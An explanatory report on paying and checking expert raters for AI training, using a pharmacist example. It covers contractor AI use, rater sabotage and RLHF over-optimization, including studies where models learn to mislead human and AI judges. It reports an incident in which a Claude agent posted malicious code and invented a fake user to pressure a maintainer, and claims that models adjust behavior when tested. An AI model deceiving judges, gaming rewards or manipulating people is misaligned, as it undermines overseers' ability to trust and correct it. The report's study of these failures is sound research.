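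The problem persists. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, reports that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had removed several of them for using AI. The contractors rate and criticize ChatGPT's responses, and some projects involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor described seeing AI use "all the time" and called it the fastest way to get fired. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

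Reviewers find these cases mostly by eye, looking for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many dashes, and work that arrives suspiciously fast. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids them to use AI detection software because it isn't reliable. It tells them to judge the overall pattern and not to tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Contractors also post examples in group chats and ask one another whether they look like AI. One of them told Cox that the answer is usually yes, but people who are looking for AI use will probably also see it in work done without AI.

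AI-detection software has a poor record with people who write in a second language. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students, and on average the detectors classified 61% of them as AI-written. Both detectors and chatbots have changed since then. Human reviewers who look for formal phrasing may make the same mistake.

Even a good reviewer will wrongly accuse many honest people of using a chatbot. If a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 explanations, a reviewer who spots 80% of those and wrongly suspects 5% of the rest will flag 80 AI-written explanations and 45 honest ones, so more than a third of the accusations will be false.

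Looking for a pattern should help. Suppose the developer removes a pharmacist only when the reviewer flags at least three of five explanations. If the reviewer's mistakes about one person are independent of each other, this rule will catch 94% of those who always use a chatbot and wrongly remove about one honest pharmacist in 900. But the mistakes aren't independent for the honest pharmacists most at risk of removal, because their natural style looks like a chatbot's in all five explanations.

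The cost of a false accusation falls mostly on the pharmacist. Someone who works 20 hours a week at $60 an hour loses $1,200 a week, while the developer loses little more than the $200 it spends to try out each possible replacement. The developer therefore has little financial reason to be careful. A false accusation may also harm the developer in ways that are harder to notice, if the experts who remain learn to add typos and wait before they click "submit". A ten-minute call in which the pharmacist explains a few recent judgments costs $10 and would clear most honest people.

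A click on "safe" or "unsafe" shows none of these signs, so the developer can instead include some gold questions that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. A careful pharmacist should miss about one in ten, while someone who pastes the questions into a chatbot will miss nearly all of them. The developer has to keep changing the questions as chatbots improve, and may eventually struggle to find any that chatbots still get wrong.

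Prevention is cheaper than detection, but it has a cost as well. In a second study, Veselovsky and colleagues roughly halved the use of language models, from around 30%, by asking workers not to use them and by making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste. When workers were asked not to use a model, though, their summaries contained fewer of the essential keywords. A developer that only wanted good summaries might have preferred the cheating. A developer that is paying $10 for a human check on a chatbot can't accept another chatbot's opinion in its place, because it could have bought that for a fraction of a cent and would have known what it was getting. (Some developers do use AI labels on purpose, which is a different matter.)

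### Answering differently because a machine is learning

People who mean well may also change their answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the proposal or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but many people turn down offers they consider unfair.

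Participants decided whether to accept splits of money proposed by another person or an AI. The researchers told only some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. The researchers ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an announcement from their university, WashU. People who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, giving up money to teach it to be fair. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, found that people did this even when they would never encounter the AI they were training.

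Participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting more offers when they played again, even after hearing that their choices would no longer train anything. The researchers concluded that this had become a habit. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) describes three later experiments they ran on whether people act this way on instinct or after deliberation.

The participants were members of the public playing for small sums, and the game has no correct answer. A pharmacist has much less room for judgment about whether warfarin and ibuprofen interact, but borderline cases do leave some. A pharmacist might tell a regular customer that one dose of a painkiller is probably fine, yet label the same advice "unsafe" when the label will train a chatbot that talks to millions of strangers.

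That pharmacist may be right, since a chatbot can't see the patient or look up their other prescriptions and may well need to be more cautious. But if some pharmacists judge the advice by what they would say themselves and others by what a chatbot should say, the developer gets ratings that mix two standards and may mistake the disagreement for carelessness. The developer should state in the instructions which standard to apply.

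The developer can cheaply test how much this matters by asking half the pharmacists "Would you say this to your own patient?" and the other half "Should a chatbot say this to anyone who asks?". With 6,000 judgments and enough pharmacists in each group, a difference of about three percentage points in the share of "unsafe" labels would usually show up. Each pharmacist should get only one of the questions, since Treiman and colleagues' result suggests that people who answer both would keep applying the standard from the first to the second.

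### Insecure work and automating one's own job

Many of these experts suspect they are training their own replacement, and they work under conditions few of them would accept in a regular job. The former journalist at Mercor, for example, worked under monitoring software on a project that was canceled. The contractor who showed Cox a termination letter had turned to AI for "a little boost" and described feeling no joy in the work.

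These workers are well documented to suffer from unpredictable hours, sudden loss of income, surveillance, and dismissals that can be hard to contest if nobody explains the evidence. There is less evidence that these conditions also harm the data. Tired and anxious people may well make more mistakes, and experiments have found that labelers' answers drift over a long session. But the reporting consists of individual accounts, none of which compares the accuracy of people in secure and insecure work. Fear of losing the job might even make some people more careful, as fear of having work rejected seemed to in Ho and colleagues' experiment.

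The most direct evidence of damage comes from a contractor who had trained models for several AI companies. The contractor told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately choosing the worst one, to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were rating responses too.

That doubt is reasonable, and it also means self-interest can't explain the sabotage. A pharmacist who mislabels 2,000 answers does almost nothing to delay the automation of pharmacy, and risks losing the work. People who mislabel answers on purpose are presumably angry or ashamed, and a larger accuracy bonus might not change their minds. If many experts felt the same way, a majority vote would no longer remove their errors.

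A saboteur who reverses every label is easy to catch. If they know the right label 90% of the time, they will get about 2 of 20 gold questions right, while coin tosses would get about 10. The Dawid-Skene method could even use their labels, by treating this person's "safe" as evidence of danger. Random clicking does more damage because the labels contain no information. Someone who reverses one label in ten is the hardest to detect, because their accuracy falls only from 90% to 82%, which looks like the work of an honest but slightly less able pharmacist.

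Monitoring software doesn't solve the problem of corner-cutting, because it records activity and not thought. If pharmacists know that fast work attracts suspicion, the quick and competent ones will leave the page open until enough time has passed, and so will the ones who pasted the question into a chatbot, so the developer pays both groups for idle time.

Bad working conditions may do the most harm by deterring experts from applying. GPQA found recruitment difficult even at almost $100 an hour, because people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income. A pharmacist with a steady job is unlikely to give it up for projects that end abruptly after two days. Giving notice before a project ends, guaranteeing a minimum number of hours and letting people appeal a dismissal would all cost money. A developer could test whether these protections are worth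 the cost by offering them to a random half of its pharmacists and comparing the two groups' accuracy and how long they stay.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot fails a question, but so do other experts | The official answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous | A second expert answers without seeing the official answer | Pay the writer only when the second expert agrees |
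| Questions turn on obscure trivia | The buyer rewards defeating the model and nothing else | Ask practicing pharmacists whether the question ever comes up | Start from questions that real patients have asked |
| Written reasons arrive fast and sound alike | The expert used a chatbot, or simply writes formally | A short call about recent judgments | Disable pasting, and allow an appeal before removing anyone |
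| Labels repeat a popular chatbot's mistakes | The expert pasted in the questions | Gold questions that the chatbot gets wrong | Stop paying for those labels and have someone else redo them |
| Gold scores are near or below chance | Random clicking or sabotage | More gold questions, checked early | End the contract and discard or reweight the labels |
| Some experts are consistently more cautious than others | They are applying different standards to a person and a machine | Give two wordings to random halves of the group | State the intended standard in the instructions |
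| Accuracy falls late in a session | Fatigue, perhaps from rushed or unpredictable work | Compare gold scores by time of day and length of session | Shorter sessions and more notice |

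## When models can mislead or outperform the experts

A pharmacist with steady work, a well-designed bonus and no wish to cheat can still approve a dangerous answer that they honestly believe is right. Training makes this worse because it pushes the chatbot toward whatever pharmacists approve, including wrong answers they find convincing.

### How approval and accuracy come apart

Suppose patients who already take five drugs ask a chatbot whether they can add a sixth. Some of its answers are plain, and these include both correct and wrong ones. A few others are wrong but persuasive, because they neatly explain how the drugs work and cite a clinical trial that never took place. A careful pharmacist with ten minutes to review each answer can't trace every claim.

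| Kind of answer | Share before training | How often pharmacists approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 60% | 70% |
| Plain and wrong | 35% | 20% |
| Persuasive and wrong | 5% | 80% |

During reinforcement learning, developers often penalize the chatbot for moving far from its original behavior. Under a standard penalty, the best-scoring mix of answers is:

`New share = old share × exp(k × approval) / Z`

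Here `k` measures how hard the training pushes toward approval, and `Z` is the number that makes the new shares add up to 100%.

| `k` | Correct answers | Answers that pharmacists approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 60% | 53% |
| 5 | 84% | 69% |
| 10 | 81% | 72% |
| 20 | 62% | 74% |
| 40 | 18% | 78% |

Light training helps because it removes the obviously wrong answers. After that, the chatbot can gain approval only by replacing correct answers with persuasive wrong ones. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who tracks only approval will think the chatbot is steadily improving.

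A bigger bonus for honesty wouldn't change this, since every pharmacist already reported what they believed. A bonus based on gold questions would help only if the senior pharmacists who decided the correct answers took long enough to discover that the trial doesn't exist.

The chatbot usually trains against a reward model, which adds its own mistakes. It might give a high score to any answer that mentions a trial, even one that a pharmacist would recognize as poor. Researchers use the term over-optimization when the reward model's score keeps rising after the real quality of the answers has peaked. A pharmacist who reads 20 answers will notice the problem if only the reward model overrates them, but reading more answers won't help if pharmacists overrate them too.

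### The 2024 experiment and its critics

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mislead real people. The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

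For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The team then hired 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers in three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs in ten minutes each. A correct judgment on the reading task paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. On the programming task, students who claimed to be certain received $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, while answering "unsure" paid $2. A student with no idea whether a program worked would average $5 by guessing and claiming certainty. As Wen and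 colleagues acknowledge, this is not a proper scoring rule, so the stated confidence means little. But the students could still expect to earn the most by choosing the verdict they thought more likely.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, specialized reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong human judgments, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
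| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the specialized reward model, people chose between the two answers less accurately than if they had tossed a coin. This wasn't from laziness, since the readers used their full three minutes and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test that a student wrote.

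Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the experiment when they examined its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The reward models, they found, never saw the passage that the questions were about. The software had also cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to find the right answer. A model without that information can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

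Chandna and colleagues retrained a newer model, Llama 3.1, with the general reward model. They showed both models the full passage and let Llama 3.1 reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its reward increased. When they went back to the original, shortened passage, Llama 3.1 learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They had computing power for only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human study.

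One version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply in which the original team defends its design. The team argues that people with a few minutes can't check a long article either, so a reward model that can't see the article is a realistic stand-in for them. That fairly describes some labeling work, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice, and withholding the article from the reward model isn't standard. For the reading task, the experiment is best read as a warning about judges who can't see what they need. A developer creates the same conditions when it asks a pharmacist to approve an answer without the patient's dose or other prescriptions.

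The programming result is harder to dismiss. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might itself have encouraged dense code. But nobody in the dispute reran that training without those limits.

### Over-optimization in a newer model

Google DeepMind found the same pattern in a much stronger model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct, and its judgments served as the reward. The team knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

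The reward from the judge kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, because the trained model increasingly wrote wrong solutions that looked right to the judge. When the team trained on the known answers instead, accuracy reached 77.3%.

The judge in this experiment saw the whole problem and could solve about two thirds of such problems itself, so the experiment avoids the flaw that Chandna and colleagues found. The results show that over-optimization persists in newer models when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. Every judge was an AI system, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people would have accepted the same wrong solutions.

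### Christiano's warning and a more hopeful view

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at a November lecture in Toronto. Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described training on human ratings as a temporary fix, because it rewards a system for scoring well rather than for helping people.

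Christiano's example came from the UK AI Security Institute's safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and the project's maintainer resisted. The agent then created a second, fake user to argue that the request was reasonable. This is one incident, but inventing another reviewer's opinion is a more worrying kind of persuasion than fabricating a citation.

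Christiano also said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, a chatbot might answer more cautiously when a question looks like one pharmacists will grade than when a patient asks. Grading a random sample of real conversations would reduce that risk.

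Kenton and colleagues are more hopeful. In a paper published three months before the lecture, they tested a possible fix by training the same model to also act as a critic that argues a solution is wrong. The judge read both sides and voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on known answers. It also stayed near its peak for much longer. Part of that stability may come from slower training, since the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and spent half of each batch on the critic.

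The two views differ mainly on what happens when models are far more capable than their judges. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano expected better graders and fixes for exploitable rewards to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Kenton and colleagues' judge was only moderately weaker than the model it graded, so their result doesn't show what happens at larger gaps. In Qiu and colleagues' tests of peer prediction, simple AI judges did worse than chance against much bigger deceptive models.

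### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

A model can cause trouble for its judges without deceiving them, simply by knowing more than they do. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem. Each answer was a number or set of numbers that would be hard to guess.

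OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of less than $3. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected one every time. The only problem it got wrong was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution relied on a loose reading of the question.

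In *TheoPhysEval*, agreement between the model and the physicist is strong evidence that both are right, because different mistakes rarely lead to the same long number. Agreement on "safe" or "unsafe" is much weaker evidence, because different mistakes can easily lead to the same answer when there are only two options.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study by physicists at Yale, found that faulty questions and answer keys are common. Experts reviewed 308 apparent errors by models on six physics tests. The model was wrong in 19 of them, automatic graders had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the question or official answer was faulty in the other 194. On four of the tests, the experts looked only at questions that one model had failed on every attempt, so faults are less common than these totals suggest. But they reviewed all 50 questions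 in CMT-Benchmark, a test written by specialists in condensed matter physics, and repaired or removed 30. These results make the errors in Humanity's Last Exam look less unusual.

One question about the energy of a magnetic system was faulty because it didn't specify which of two common conventions to use. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Someone who works in the field every day can easily forget that another convention exists.

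Once a model is more accurate than the people who wrote the answer key, a disagreement with the key is more likely to be their mistake than the model's. Suppose a model and a pharmacist label the same 2,000 answers about drugs, the pharmacist is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| Model's accuracy | Answers on which they disagree | How often the pharmacist is right when they disagree |
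|---|---|---|
| 80% | 520 | 69% |
| 90% | 360 | 50% |
| 98% | 232 | 16% |

In the last row, the 232 disagreements include 196 of the pharmacist's 200 mistakes. Having a second pharmacist recheck them would cost $2,320, far less than repeating the whole batch. The second pharmacist shouldn't know which label came from the model. The developer should also recheck a small random sample of the agreements, because a model that learned from the same pharmacist will repeat the pharmacist's mistakes, and those won't show up as disagreements.

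Gold questions need an appeals process for the same reason. If the official answer is wrong, a pharmacist who answers correctly loses money and learns to guess the official answer instead. The developer could pay $50 for each successful challenge. If a challenge takes $20 worth of time, it is worth making when the pharmacist is more than 40% sure of winning.

Ansari and colleagues warn that training on faulty answer keys can also penalize correct reasoning. Disputed items are therefore the most valuable to fix first.

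Chandra and colleagues still see an important role for physicists in deciding which questions are worth asking. In their experience, AI agents that suggest new problems focus on details that people find uninteresting, and they are poor at switching to a simpler question when the original is too hard. The researchers say they haven't measured this, but it suggests paying some experts to choose problems, even in fields where models can already solve them.

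### Four ways to help the judges

In the six-drug example, the pharmacists only need to approve the correct answer more often than the persuasive wrong one. If help cuts approval of persuasive wrong answers from 80% to 60% without changing the other rates, training at `k` = 40 produces 99.8% correct answers instead of 18%. Researchers have tried four kinds of help, and each changes what experts should be paid to do.

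| Kind of help | What people still have to judge | What to pay them for |
|---|---|---|
| AI critics | Whether a criticism is true and serious | Verdicts on criticisms, including some that the developer knows are false |
| Splitting the task | Each part, and whether the parts answer the question | Checking single claims, with a senior expert to review the whole |
| Proofs and tests | Whether the proof or test covers what the buyer wanted | Writing tests, and finding bad answers that pass them |
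| AI labels based on written principles | What the principles should be, and whether the AI applies them correctly | Writing the principles, and a small number of slow, careful labels |

**AI critics.** An AI critic could flag to the pharmacist that the cited trial doesn't seem to exist, which takes two minutes to confirm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes research in which people with AI-written critiques caught more bugs in a model's code than people without them. It adds that the critique may be hard to judge too, in which case a second AI system could criticize the first.

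In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how different explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. Groups of 25 high-school graduates judged a model's answers to hard science and mathematics questions from entrance exams. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The share of wrong answers accepted in this table is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

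| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Of the explanations tested, only arguments on both sides clearly led people to accept fewer wrong answers than they did when shown the answer alone. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so some of the difference could be luck. People who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgments overall, but mainly because they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Two-sided arguments are preferable for drug safety, where accepting a wrong answer does the most harm.

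A critic can also mislead. When Kenton and colleagues let their critic write without a length limit, it won almost every time because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room for a complicated objection. A developer that uses critics should therefore include false criticisms of good answers among its gold questions, so that pharmacists can't earn their bonus by always agreeing with the critic.

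**Splitting the task.** Adding a sixth drug to five others creates five new pairs, and a pharmacist can look up each pair separately. The best evidence for this approach is from mathematics, where OpenAI's labels on individual steps worked well. But if each check is independently right 90% of the time, all five will be right only 59% of the time.

An answer can also be wrong even when all its parts are correct. Ansari and colleagues examined a physics question whose answer was the sum of three numbers. On each of its four attempts, the model found all three numbers correctly but then added their reciprocals. Similarly, three drugs might each raise the risk of bleeding only slightly but be dangerous together, so someone has to judge the whole list.

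**Proofs and tests.** Software can check some mathematical proofs line by line, and it rejects a faulty step however persuasive the writing is. People still have to check that the theorem in the software is the one they meant. Tests of programs give much weaker protection. In the 2024 experiment, the models learned to write programs that passed the simple tests but failed the rest. When Wen and colleagues trained on the full set of tests instead, the model's programs improved, and its faulty ones misled people far less often.

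Automatic checks can also reject good work. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, two of the tests used graders that compared formulas by fixed rules, and 88 of 130 apparent errors were correct answers that these graders had rejected. One rejected `P/(3√6)` because the official answer was the equivalent `√6·P/18`. For the chatbot, software can check whether a dose exceeds the legal maximum, but not whether a warning will frighten a patient into stopping a necessary drug. Pharmacists' time is well spent looking for dangerous answers that pass every check.

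**AI labels based on written principles** work like a rubric, in that people write the rules and an AI judge applies them. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that training on a model's checklist grades worked better than training on other automatic feedback on most tests. A leading reward model did much better than the checklist method on one test but made the trained model worse on two others. Some reward models beat the checklist method on a standard test for judges but were worse for training, so a developer should test the resulting chatbot as well as the judge.

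Experts are still needed to check how good the judge is. For *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts first labeled solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The team compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with those labels and found an F1 score of 0.90 (F1 is the measure that macro-F1 averages). They then used the model to label the rest.

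The experts' own labels also need checking. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by an AI judge and found that 22 were valid. The original labels recorded only whether an answer repeated one particular false claim, but the judge had flagged other errors.

A single check before training isn't enough, because Kenton and colleagues' judge got worse as the model learned to exploit it. The developer should keep sending pharmacists fresh answers from the chatbot, especially those the AI judge scores highly. This needs far fewer labels than training a reward model, which fits Greenblatt's view that extra spending on experts adds little.

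With $15,000, the developer could have three pharmacists each spend ten minutes per answer on 500 answers, or have one pharmacist spend an hour per answer on 250. The second option is better for catching persuasive mistakes, because three hurried pharmacists may all believe an answer that cites a nonexistent trial, while one with an hour has time to look for the trial.
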